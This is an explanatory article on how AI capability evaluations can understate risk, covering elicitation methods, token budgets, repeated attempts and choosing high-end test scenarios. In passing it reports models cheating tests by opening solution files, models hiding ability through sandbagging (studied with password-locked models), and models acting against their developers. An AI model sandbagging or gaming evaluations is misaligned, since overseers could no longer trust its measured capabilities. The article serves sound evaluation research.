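# Choosing high-end test scenarios for AI systems when capability and elicitation are uncertain

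## What a capability test shows and why a high-end scenario is needed

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks under chosen conditions and scores the results. Developers, government institutes and outside testing firms run these evaluations, often to find out whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. They can seldom test the harm itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, points out that nobody can check directly whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help. Evaluators use proxy tasks instead, such as a multiple-choice test about how to synthesise a pathogen.

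Test scores matter because developers and regulators set thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they require stronger safeguards. The European Union's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (GPAI means general-purpose AI) requires developers who sign it to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. Those developers therefore have to defend a claim about what the model cannot do. Tests support such claims much less well than claims about what a model can do.

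### One failed cyber task

In a capture-the-flag task, a common computer security exercise, the evaluator hides a short string of text, the flag, in a computer system with a known weakness. The model succeeds if it breaks in and returns the string. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite of 71 such tasks at the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. A language model by itself only produces text, so evaluators add software, called a scaffold, that lets it use tools, keep notes and work in many steps. The model had five separate attempts at each task, and each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads or writes). The software reported only whether the model had found the flag, not whether it had made partial progress.

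Suppose a model fails one of these tasks five times out of five. The evaluator records the task as unsolved, a reader concludes that the model cannot do it, and a newspaper may eventually report that "AI can't hack". *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates the same kind of overgeneralization with an invented medical case. Researchers test one small model with its reasoning mode off and no tools or web search. They write in their abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and the headline says that AI does. Nobody has lied, but the reports no longer include the test conditions. Without those conditions, in Gringras and Salahshoor's view, a claim about capability is only a claim about a test configuration.

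For the cyber task that list has at least four entries: this model version, this scaffold, this token budget and this number of attempts.

A capability test measures one version of a model, as one provider served it on the day of the test. The developer may release an improved version a month later. The provider may also be running a compressed copy that performs worse than the original, which evaluators can miss if they look only at average scores. For this reason, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, asks testers to record the version and the provider. It also asks them to note whether the model's safeguards were on, since a model that refuses a hacking task gets the same score of zero as one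 that tries and fails.

The scaffold, the software around the model, can also cause a failure. Perhaps the model found the weakness, but the scaffold cut off long outputs and the password was in the part it cut. A small repair to the scaffold might turn the failure into a success with no change to the model. A better prompt could do the same, as could a tool the evaluator did not think to supply or a second copy of the model to criticise the first one's plan.

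The token budget limits inference compute, which is the computation used to run a model rather than to train it. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a sound attack also scores zero. McFadyen and colleagues compare a tight budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure, and they warn that a failure may mean only that the budget ran out. Fifty million tokens is generous by the standards of published tests, but it is still a limit that somebody chose.

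Five failed attempts are weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than they look. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the absence of a capability as a statistical claim that the true success rate $p$ lies below some rate $p_0$ that matters for safety. The evaluator tests this claim using the number of successes $k$ in $n$ independent trials. Here $n = 5$ and $k = 0$. A model that solved the task in 45% of its attempts would still fail five times in a row with probability $0.55^5$, or about 5%, so at 95% confidence the five failures exclude only success rates above roughly 45%. A much lower rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. At a success rate of 5%, five independent attempts will all fail with probability 77%, but a hundred will produce at least one success with probability above 99%.

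### What a success proves and a failure does not

If the model had captured the flag even once, the evaluator would have had a lower bound on its capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) hold in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a completed task conclusively establishes that the capability is present. Better tools or longer use might show that the model can do more, but they cannot undo that result.

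Even a success on a capability test may not be genuine. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models sometimes score by finding the answer online or by opening a solution file left in the test environment. A genuine success on one task also does not show how far the ability carries over to others. Barnett and Thiergart make this point, noting that real attacks do not come from a standard test set.

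A failure shows only that the evaluator did not obtain the ability under the test conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. A decision about a threshold needs an upper bound, which is a level that the evaluator argues the true value does not exceed. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot supply one, because there is no principled way to tell whether an evaluator has drawn out the best that a model can do. They add that later training, a new scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model could let it succeed at a task that it previously failed.

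Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound. This conflicts with the point above less than it seems to, because the bound holds for particular models in a particular deployment, with the models and their surroundings fixed. Barnett and Thiergart accept that where the worry is human misuse, evaluators need only consider what humans could draw out of the model, and that evaluators who were reliably better at this than any attacker could in principle assess the risk. They do not think current evaluations meet that standard, and they do not extend the concession to a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, because it might use abilities that no tester found. An upper bound on everything a model could ever do looks out of reach. People can at least argue about a narrower bound on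 what a stated kind of actor could get from the model, under stated conditions and for a stated time, though it rests on premises that may fail.

### Three drivers

An evaluator making such a claim has to say what might differ between the test and the real world. Three uncertain quantities, here called drivers, account for most of the possible difference.

A model's capability is what it can do on a kind of task under stated conditions. Capability varies between models and between versions of the same model.

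Elicitation means drawing out a model's ability through prompting, tools, scaffolds or further training. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also includes generating several candidate answers and keeping the best. According to the institute, malicious actors differ in their technical skill with these methods, their expert knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test obtained and the best performance a specified actor could obtain from the same model.

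Deployment exposure is how long, how often and in how many copies people use the model after the test. The token budget and the number of attempts represent it on a small scale in the test. Deployment exposure overlaps with elicitation, because keeping the best of a hundred answers is an elicitation technique that also takes a hundred attempts. An evaluator who adds up the effects of the two drivers therefore has to avoid counting the same tokens twice.

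A test with each driver set at its expected value uses the model as it stands, the evaluator's usual scaffold, and a budget that fits an ordinary working session. This suits an evaluator who wants to know how a model will serve ordinary customers, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that elicitation need not always aim at a model's upper limit. It does not suit a test for severe misuse, where the concern is not the expected user. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European code requires elicitation that matches the abilities of potential misusers as well as the model's expected use.

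Suppose a model of moderate ability fails the cyber task at expected values, and the developer releases it. Six months later, a skilled group takes the same model, adds a scaffold that others have published since the release, and runs two hundred copies for three weeks. The earlier failure is very weak evidence of what this group will achieve, and measured gains from elicitation and larger token budgets are big enough to make this a practical concern.

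Developers can allow for this with a safety margin, which is the distance between the level they test or permit and the level they judge dangerous. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might justify the claim that a system is safe, argues that better scaffolds after release are hard to rule out, so anyone who relies on a model lacking dangerous capabilities needs a large margin. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* also requires a margin, and developers must account for weak elicitation in the tests and for capability improvements after the assessment. The code requires only that the margin's size be appropriate for the risk, so developers have the difficult task of working out how far the drivers could move, and how far they could move together.

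Testing every combination would settle the matter, but no one can do it. Five levels for each of the three drivers make 125 combinations. Running 71 tasks five times each on every combination would take 44,375 runs for just one kind of risk. Some combinations can't be tested yet because they involve next year's model or a scaffold that nobody has written. The results would also go out of date as soon as methods improved.

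### One demanding scenario in place of many

A more practical approach is to test a high-end scenario, a single condition set well above the expected one, so that the evaluator can also use the result to judge milder conditions. In the cyber case, this might combine the strongest available model, even if it is stronger than the one up for release, with the best scaffold a specialist team can build and a budget far beyond ordinary use. If that combination still fails the task, the evaluator has some reason to think that a moderate model in fairly skilled hands would fail too.

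Redwood Research describes a version of this idea for elicitation alone. The developer has the model tested by a "bounding adversary", someone at least as dangerous as the attacker the developer fears. A hundred full-time contractors trying to misuse a model could stand in for lone terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled, but not for the whole machine-learning research community, whose published methods keep improving. For that case, Redwood Research recommends forecasting the improvements and repeating the evaluation as methods advance. This works only while the developer keeps the model on its own secure servers, because the model's files can't be recalled once they are public.

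A high-end scenario extends the substitution to all three drivers. Write $h(c, e, x)$ for how bad the outcome is at capability $c$, elicitation $e$ and exposure $x$. A test at the point $(c^*, e^*, x^*)$ then covers every combination for which

$$h(c, e, x) \le h(c^*, e^*, x^*).$$

The set of those combinations is the scenario's coverage. Part of it is easy to establish. If increasing a driver never makes the outcome milder, the scenario covers every combination at or below the tested point on all three drivers. Mixed combinations are harder to judge and matter more. An example is a weaker model than the tested one, used by somebody better at elicitation than the testers were. The scenario covers that combination only if the tested model's extra capability adds at least as much to performance as the user's extra skill. To find out, evaluators have to measure how much each driver adds.

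Climate scientists and engineers have long had to choose high-end cases for outcomes that depend on several uncertain factors. Their methods are relevant to how an AI evaluator decides which combinations of factors one case should cover and how severe that case should be.

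## How much better elicitation raises performance

How far a high-end scenario covers weaker models used by more skilled people depends on how much the extra skill improves performance. Measured gains range from none to the equivalent of thousands of times more training compute. Much of that variation depends on how thoroughly the developer had trained the model beforehand.

It also depends on who is doing the eliciting. To put the elicitation gap into a formula, write $S(M, m)$ for the score of model $M$ on a fixed set of tasks when someone elicits it by method $m$. Let $m_0$ be the testers' method, and let $A$ be the set of methods that a stated actor has the skill, data and money to use. The gap for that actor is

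$$G = \max_{m \in A} S(M, m) - S(M, m_0).$$

The gap between a test result and the performance an actor can elicit depends on the actor. A hobbyist with a chat window can try a few hundred prompts, while a funded group that has the model's files can also train it further. The gap can be negative if the testers know methods that the actor doesn't. A developer who hires a "bounding adversary" hopes for a negative gap, and Redwood Research suggests comparing the testers' labour and skills with the actor's to judge whether that hope is reasonable.

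### Where the gains come from

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token from all the text before it. Prompting relies on this, because changing the opening text can change the model's behaviour considerably without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews the techniques of the time, including few-shot prompting, which puts some solved examples before the question. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. This helps with arithmetic because a model that must answer at once has nowhere to keep intermediate results.

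Tools and scaffolds move part of the work outside the model. Davidson and colleagues describe how researchers taught a model with 6.7 billion weights to call a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. The model then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. A scaffold can also run the code that a model writes and return the error messages, or divide a job among several copies of the model.

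Fine-tuning briefly continues the model's training on worked examples of the task. This changes the weights, though sometimes so little that it would be odd to call the result a different model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* compared the improvement from fully fine-tuning a model with the improvement from training only a few randomly chosen weights. Training between 10 and 100 weights recovered up to half of the full improvement, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. So few weights can hardly contain a new skill, which suggests that the model already had most of the ability before fine-tuning.

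Reinforcement learning doesn't require worked examples. The model attempts a task many times, a scorer grades each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the model never succeeds, there are no successful attempts to reinforce.

People can also help during the task. Someone who knows the subject can spot a mistake, supply a missing fact or tell the model which of two plans to pursue. The AI Security Institute notes that such a person can also assess the model's output. Automated tests don't include this help. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes studies of how much a model helps a human user from its guidance on automated testing, so an evaluator could follow that guidance and still miss this part of the gap.

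When elicitation involves training, the extra performance may come from new capability rather than capability the model already had. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, illustrate the distinction with prompts. Telling a model to imitate a professional translator elicits French it already knows, whereas including a French–English dictionary in the prompt supplies the French. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) counts training as elicitation if it only makes the model more reliable at behaviour it could already reach, and as creation if it extends what the model can reach. *Bits That Count* proposes telling the two apart by measuring how much generalisable information a model absorbs during training. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching,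 in many cases a few bits from a single example.

For misuse, the distinction between eliciting an ability and teaching it matters mainly because it affects the resources an attacker needs. An attack does the same harm either way, so both methods belong in $A$ if the actor has the resources to use them. But an ability that one training example can elicit is available to almost anyone who can train the model.

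### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure of better elicitation is how many percentage points it adds to a model's success rate on a set of tasks. In March 2024 a group of evaluators published this measurement for two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They used 195 moderately easy tasks, including programming exercises, server repairs and questions that required web research, and allowed 500,000 tokens per task. With the same kind of basic scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4, trained only to predict text, solved about 5% of the tasks, while the version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved about 30%. The improvement came from post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a raw model into one that follows instructions, and was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

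The evaluators then tried to raise the score themselves by improving the prompts, adding tools for browsing and editing files, and training a second model to pick the best of eight proposed actions at every step. The score rose from 30% to 38%, which was not statistically significant. Two well-known open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than the evaluators' own basic one.

This is some evidence, though not conclusive, that outsiders find it hard to improve a model's performance much once its developer has trained it competently for a kind of work. The evaluators had no access to the weights and could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. Few of the tasks resembled dangerous ones, where OpenAI may have put in less effort and left more room for improvement. In the evidence's favor, the evaluators had chosen tasks that agents of that period could sometimes solve, and such a suite tends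 to exaggerate differences between agents.

Percentage points also don't carry over from one test to another, since five points on a hard test may represent more progress than fifteen on an easy one. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Suppose a model trained with an amount of compute $C$ scores $p$, and the same model with some enhancement scores $p^*$. The next step is to estimate the training compute $C'$ that would take an unenhanced model to $p^*$. Then

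$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

Training the tool-using model that beat GPT-3 took about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, while training GPT-3 took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$. GPT-3 used roughly 20 times the compute and still performed worse, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is more than 20. The exact value is unknown because nobody trained a larger model that matched the tool-using one. Many published CEG figures are lower bounds of this kind.

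| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | more than 26 on one language benchmark, about 2 on others | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | about 9 on two mathematics benchmarks, less on others | none | up to 10 times |
| Calculator, search and other tools | more than 20 for facts and mathematics, none for translation | about 0.1% | unchanged |
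| Agent scaffold that searches over possible actions | more than 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 times |
| Second model choosing among 100 answers | more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training to follow instructions | more than 3,900 for following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | about 0.3% | unchanged |

The same technique can have a CEG of 20 on one kind of task and give no gain on another, so a single CEG is weak evidence of how dangerous a model might become. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and do not have high confidence in any individual figure. The measure also doesn't work for tasks that a bare model can't attempt. For example, a scaffold that lets a language model play Minecraft has no meaningful CEG, although it obviously changes what the system can do.

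The figures are also old, describing models from before the end of 2023. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from chain of thought when they used data from more recent models. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that models from early 2023 had no reasoning mode, whereas frontier models of 2026 support reasoning modes and tool use. Developers have usually built much of the gain in the table into the models that evaluators start from today. The AI Security Institute says that research finds improvements comparable to increasing training compute between five and twenty times. Although that range fairly summarizes what the 2023 techniques did for models of that time, it is a poor estimate of the gain still available from a current model.

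Points and compute-equivalent gains share a weakness, which is that nobody knows the best score the model could have reached. Greenblatt and colleagues dealt with this by building models whose best score they did know. They trained each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. With $S_{\text{locked}}$ for the score before elicitation, $S_{\text{password}}$ for the score with the password and $S_{\text{elicited}}$ for the score after elicitation, the share recovered is

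$$R = \frac{S_{\text{elicited}} - S_{\text{locked}}}{S_{\text{password}} - S_{\text{locked}}}.$$

Fine-tuning on a single good worked example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that call for a long answer, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject also unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each with a different password.

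Examples from a weaker model worked much less well, and performance often stayed well below the known maximum however many the researchers used. This is a problem for evaluations of very capable models, because people may be unable to write examples as good as the model's best work. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities with examples from an earlier Claude, and they think this weakens the conclusions. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability in two of the tasks, writing code and criticising it, provided the locked model was already right fairly often. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak at the subject that it seldom produced a correct solution to learn from.

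Later work suggests that these recovery rates are optimistic. A password-locked model may have learned only a simple rule about when to perform. Even in the 2024 study, small models trained with the lock from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that hide ability because of goals of their own. According to *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), success against an easy test model mainly shows that the model is weak, not that the method is strong. That paper's own test models are more resistant to both prompting and further training. A method that recovers 95% of a password-locked ability could do much worse on an ability that a model hides for some other reason.

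### OpenAI's strengthened open-weight model

The elicitation gap matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then train the model further. OpenAI faced this in 2025 with gpt-oss, its open-weight model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) first described who might misuse the model: a technically expert group with strong training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the resources to build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the role of that group and trained the larger version of gpt-oss to comply with dangerous requests and to perform as well as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

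OpenAI compared the strengthened model with its closed model o3 and with three open-weight models from other developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). It had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model at that level could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

The training helped a good deal in biology. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the strengthened model scored higher than human experts. It still scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and below it on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

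The extra training barely improved the cybersecurity results. On professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, the gain was within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, where a model must chain many steps together, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints, so a little human help mattered more than the extra training. Wallace and colleagues also tried other training and sampling methods, but none added more than four percentage points. Removing refusals could not help, because the original model had never refused these tasks. It failed mostly because it managed time badly, used tools clumsily and gave up too early. OpenAI had already trained at length against these general weaknesses, which fits the 2024 finding about GPT-4.

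According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the strengthened model did not reach High in either field.

That conclusion has limits. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short of the maximum because their training data were limited and their scaffolds were simple, and other researchers had already gained from more elaborate ones. They didn't strengthen the competing open-weight models, so they underestimate those models' worst-case capabilities. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the real tasks. The stated actor also uses the methods of mid-2025, but the weights will still be available to people who have the methods of 2028. Wallace and colleagues also warn that when each release is compared with existing models, a series of open releases, each only slightly better than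 the last, could reach a high level of risk without any single one looking like a large step.

### Why elicitation needs held-out tasks

Elicitation can also produce a score that is too high. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns about overfitting, in which an evaluator tunes the method so closely to particular tasks that the improvement doesn't carry over to others.

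Choosing the best of many prompts can make elicitation seem to raise performance even when the prompts make no difference. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 50 tasks whatever the prompt, and an evaluator tries 20 prompts and keeps the best. The score for a single prompt has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 / 50}$, or about 6.5 percentage points, and the highest of 20 such scores is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. The best prompt will therefore score around 42%, and the evaluator will seem to have gained 12 points. On 50 held-out tasks, which nobody used while developing the method, the same prompt's expected score is 30%.

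Overestimating a dangerous ability can be risky, even if it seems safe. An evaluator who believes the prompt added those 12 points will use the same useless prompt in the next test and, if the model fails, report that it failed under strong elicitation.

Fine-tuning makes the problem worse, since the model can memorise answers. Greenblatt and colleagues kept a fifth of their problems for the final measurement, and Wallace and colleagues left the professional-level cyber tasks out of training. Some failures on held-out tasks are trivial, such as a formatting error that any real user would fix in a minute, and counting these as inability would be misleading. Some evaluators therefore repair trivial failures even during the final test, but use only the development tasks to work on genuine weaknesses.

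The AI Security Institute has turned practices like these into a checklist for its own teams. They set a baseline against which to measure any gain, decide what kind of analysis to do, and run a small pilot. They also guard against test answers leaking into training and consider how the training tasks differ from the test tasks. To improve elicitation, they fix glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through prompting techniques that might help. Researchers report failed attempts as well as successful ones so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. Reporting them also makes estimates of the usual gain more accurate, because an average based only on successes would be far too high.

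The institute describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and treats the more creative items on the list as norms that are still changing. A checklist like this makes experiments easier to compare, but evaluators can't use it to decide when to stop trying to elicit better performance.

### Weak elicitation in published research

Most published tests fall well short of that standard. In a 2026 audit, Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They placed the tested models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a value of 150. They compared each paper's models with the best one publicly available when its researchers ran the test.

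The median paper was 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9 points that separate Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its later and larger Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave the date of testing, so the auditors had to estimate the other dates. Among the 746 papers with both a stated date and a model on the scale, the median gap was 3.52 points. The finding that papers lag looks solid, but the size of the lag depends heavily on the estimated dates.

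Much of this gap reflects capability, since the researchers tested an older or smaller model. The evidence on elicitation comes from what the papers omit. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers about models with a reasoning mode said whether it was on, and among abstracts the share was 2.2%. Yet the auditors estimate that about half of all abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general.

Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how small shortfalls might accumulate. If each of nine settings lowers a test's measured performance by 10%, and the losses multiply, only $0.9^9$, or 39%, of the achievable performance remains. They stress that real settings interact and can compensate for one another. They did not rerun any of the studies, so nobody knows how many of the reported failures would become successes with a current model and good elicitation. A safety evaluator can't treat the academic record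 as evidence of inability, or safely assume that the studies missed a large amount of performance.

### Whether the gap is predictable

To set a safety margin, an evaluator needs to know how much elicitation will improve performance in the future, and people who work on evaluations disagree about whether anyone can predict this. Davidson and colleagues recommended such a margin in 2023, calling it a "safety buffer". *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, by Eli and Joel, was an early attempt to forecast how large the margin should be. Eli and Joel used compute-equivalent gains and acknowledged that their work contained a lot of guesswork.

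The optimists expect elicitation to behave like other inputs to AI performance. Gains would follow a regular curve with diminishing returns, and new scaffolds would rarely greatly improve a model that people had already worked on seriously. An evaluator could then record how much a given amount of money and labour had improved performance in the past, predict the gain from ten or a hundred times as much, and set the margin at, say, the 95th percentile of the prediction. The result would be a probability that later experience could show to be wrong, rather than a proof that the model can't do something.

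*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* provides the best evidence for this view. In its experiments, the share of performance recovered followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained weights grew. This held across tasks, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models. The small gains that outside evaluators added to GPT-4 in 2024, and that OpenAI added to its own model in cybersecurity, also support this view.

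However, none of this evidence shows how much a different elicitation method could raise performance. The logistic curve levels off at the performance that full fine-tuning reached in the same experiments, so it describes only how quickly a known method approaches its own ceiling. Likewise, the failure of several existing techniques to improve a model shows only that those techniques are exhausted on those tasks.

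The pessimists point out that a single new technique can matter more than years of small refinements. The 2023 survey offers some support for this view. Some techniques helped larger models but did little for small ones, so results from an older model may not predict those for its successor. Combining techniques can also produce surprisingly large gains. On two mathematics benchmarks, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 67 from training on carefully cleaned data, and more than 2,000 when they added a majority vote among many answers.

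Past gains are a weak cap on future gains, even without any acceleration. Suppose ten more techniques appear, drawn from the same pool as the fourteen in the survey. Each of the twenty-four is equally likely to have the largest gain, so the chance that a new technique sets the record is $10/24$, or about 42%. The chance could be lower if researchers found the easy improvements first, or higher if more people are now looking. In either case, a margin equal to the largest gain seen so far would not be especially cautious.

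An evaluator could set a bound on the gains from better elicitation without forecasting new techniques. Developers now train models intensively on tasks that a computer can check, such as programming, and have probably drawn out most of what the models can do there. The evaluator could assume that better elicitation might eventually bring performance on neglected tasks up to about the same standard. OpenAI's results roughly fit this assumption, with large gains in biology and small ones in cybersecurity, although much of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser. It is hard to decide what counts as the same standard when one task is repairing a program and the other is planning an experiment.

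On present evidence, regularity is a reasonable assumption for known techniques on a model that its developer has already trained heavily for that kind of task. A margin based on this assumption needs an expiry date, because the evidence doesn't cover techniques that nobody has invented yet. The margin also needs a stated token budget. Several of the largest gains in the 2023 survey came from methods that made each use of the model 10 to 200 times more expensive, and an actor with enough money can raise that multiple further than the testers did.

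## How compute, repeated attempts and longer use raise performance

An actor can get more from a model than the testers did in four ways: letting a single run continue for longer with more tokens, making more attempts from scratch, running more copies at once to shorten the wait, or using the model for more months after its release. All four count as deployment exposure, but they raise performance by different amounts and for different reasons.

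The length of even a single run depends on whether one counts actions or their consequences. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) includes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which the model's only effects on the outside world were to rename an account and send a message to the wrong person.

The exposure $x$ in the coverage formula is therefore a list rather than one number:

$$x = (T, k, N, t),$$

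where $T$ is the number of tokens per attempt, $k$ the number of attempts, $N$ the number of copies running at once and $t$ the time since release. A test with five attempts of 50 million tokens each can use 250 million tokens altogether. It doesn't follow that the test covers one run of 250 million tokens, or a hundred runs of 2.5 million.

### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

A tight token limit alone can cause a model to fail. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a model limited to 115,000 output tokens passed only 1 of 48 runs on construction tasks because it used up its tokens before it had written anything. With the limit doubled, it passed 32 of 62 runs on a single machine. In a small control batch, the instructions still gave the old limit while the software enforced the new one, and the model passed all four runs, so the earlier failures were caused by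 the enforced limit rather than the stated one.

In a study for the AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen and colleagues measured how larger budgets affected performance on seven benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). Their main experiment covered five benchmarks and six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. For the other two benchmarks, both on cybersecurity, they reused earlier AISI results from an overlapping set of models, bringing the total to twelve models. Each model attempted every task five times.

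Their methods were deliberately simple. They set token limits 10 to 1,000 times higher than usual. When a run's text exceeded 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with its own summary and continued. It could also submit an answer, think again and submit another, up to 999 times, but a second model ended the run if three or more consecutive answers meant the same thing. They ran everything in the main experiment under two conditions, one where the software only confirmed that it had saved the answer and one where it reported whether the answer was correct.

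| Benchmark | Kind of task | Usual token budget | Tested budget | Average gain, in percentage points | Curve at the tested limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | work at a computer's command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | rising for all six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro | changes to real software | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | rising for some |
| FrontierMath | expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | rising for most newer models |
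| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | flat for most |
| HealthBench | medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | flat for all six |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | breaking into a small system | not compared | 50 million | not compared | rising for all ten models |
| The Last Ones | attack on a simulated network | not compared | 100 million | not compared | rising for three of five |

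The size of a gain depends heavily on where the comparison starts. The two software benchmarks gained little in the table because people already run them with millions of tokens. AISI's later summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports that performance on the same two benchmarks rose by about 25% when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Quoting only the 25% or only the 0.3 points would give a misleading picture of software engineering.

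The gains behind these averages also vary widely between models. The spread is more than 10 points on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve tasks. The newer models may have seen some of those problems in training.

Readers usually can't make this kind of comparison with other published scores. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 earlier sources that reported results on these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token budget.

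### How to read a curve of performance against tokens

The curves behind the table plot the share of runs that have produced a correct answer within $T$ tokens. On the benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, a run counts as solved from its first correct answer onwards, even if the model later changes its answer, so these curves can't fall as $T$ increases.

If a model's score is still rising at the budget limit, that score is a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's cyber tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models.

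Success on the cyber tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

$$s(T) \approx a + b \log_2 T.$$

Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points, $b$, so each further gain of the same size takes many more tokens than the last. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of 25 points for 25 times the tokens. If the trend continued, the next 25 points would take another factor of 25, or 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

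AISI and Irregular suggest that evaluators track the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It starts high because small budgets produce few successes, falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is a sensible place to stop when measuring what an attack would typically cost, but it is too early for an upper bound, since a determined attacker may accept a higher cost per success. At the 50-million-token limit, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so a tester's total cost depends mainly on the number of tasks and repeats.

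A flat curve is harder to interpret. It may mean that the model can't do any better, or that something in the test stopped it from using the extra tokens. HealthBench has the clearest apparent plateau of the seven, with all six models levelling off within the usual 16,000 tokens. But without feedback, every HealthBench run ended before using its 10 million tokens because the model kept giving the same answer. The curve shows that the models stopped producing new answers under this scaffold, but it doesn't show what they could achieve with 10 million tokens of fresh work on a medical question. McFadyen and colleagues list limited medical knowledge, an insensitive automatic grader and an unsuitable scaffold as possible explanations.

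A curve can also be labelled "rising" on the basis of very few successes. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if its slope at the limit, measured over the last doubling of tokens, is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. A curve therefore counts as rising if the last doubling added more than about 0.3 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, with 100 tasks and five runs of each under one feedback condition, two successes during that doubling are enough. On FrontierMath, one is enough. A single model could easily get the label by luck, but luck is a much less convincing explanation for the results on TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, where every model's curve was still rising.

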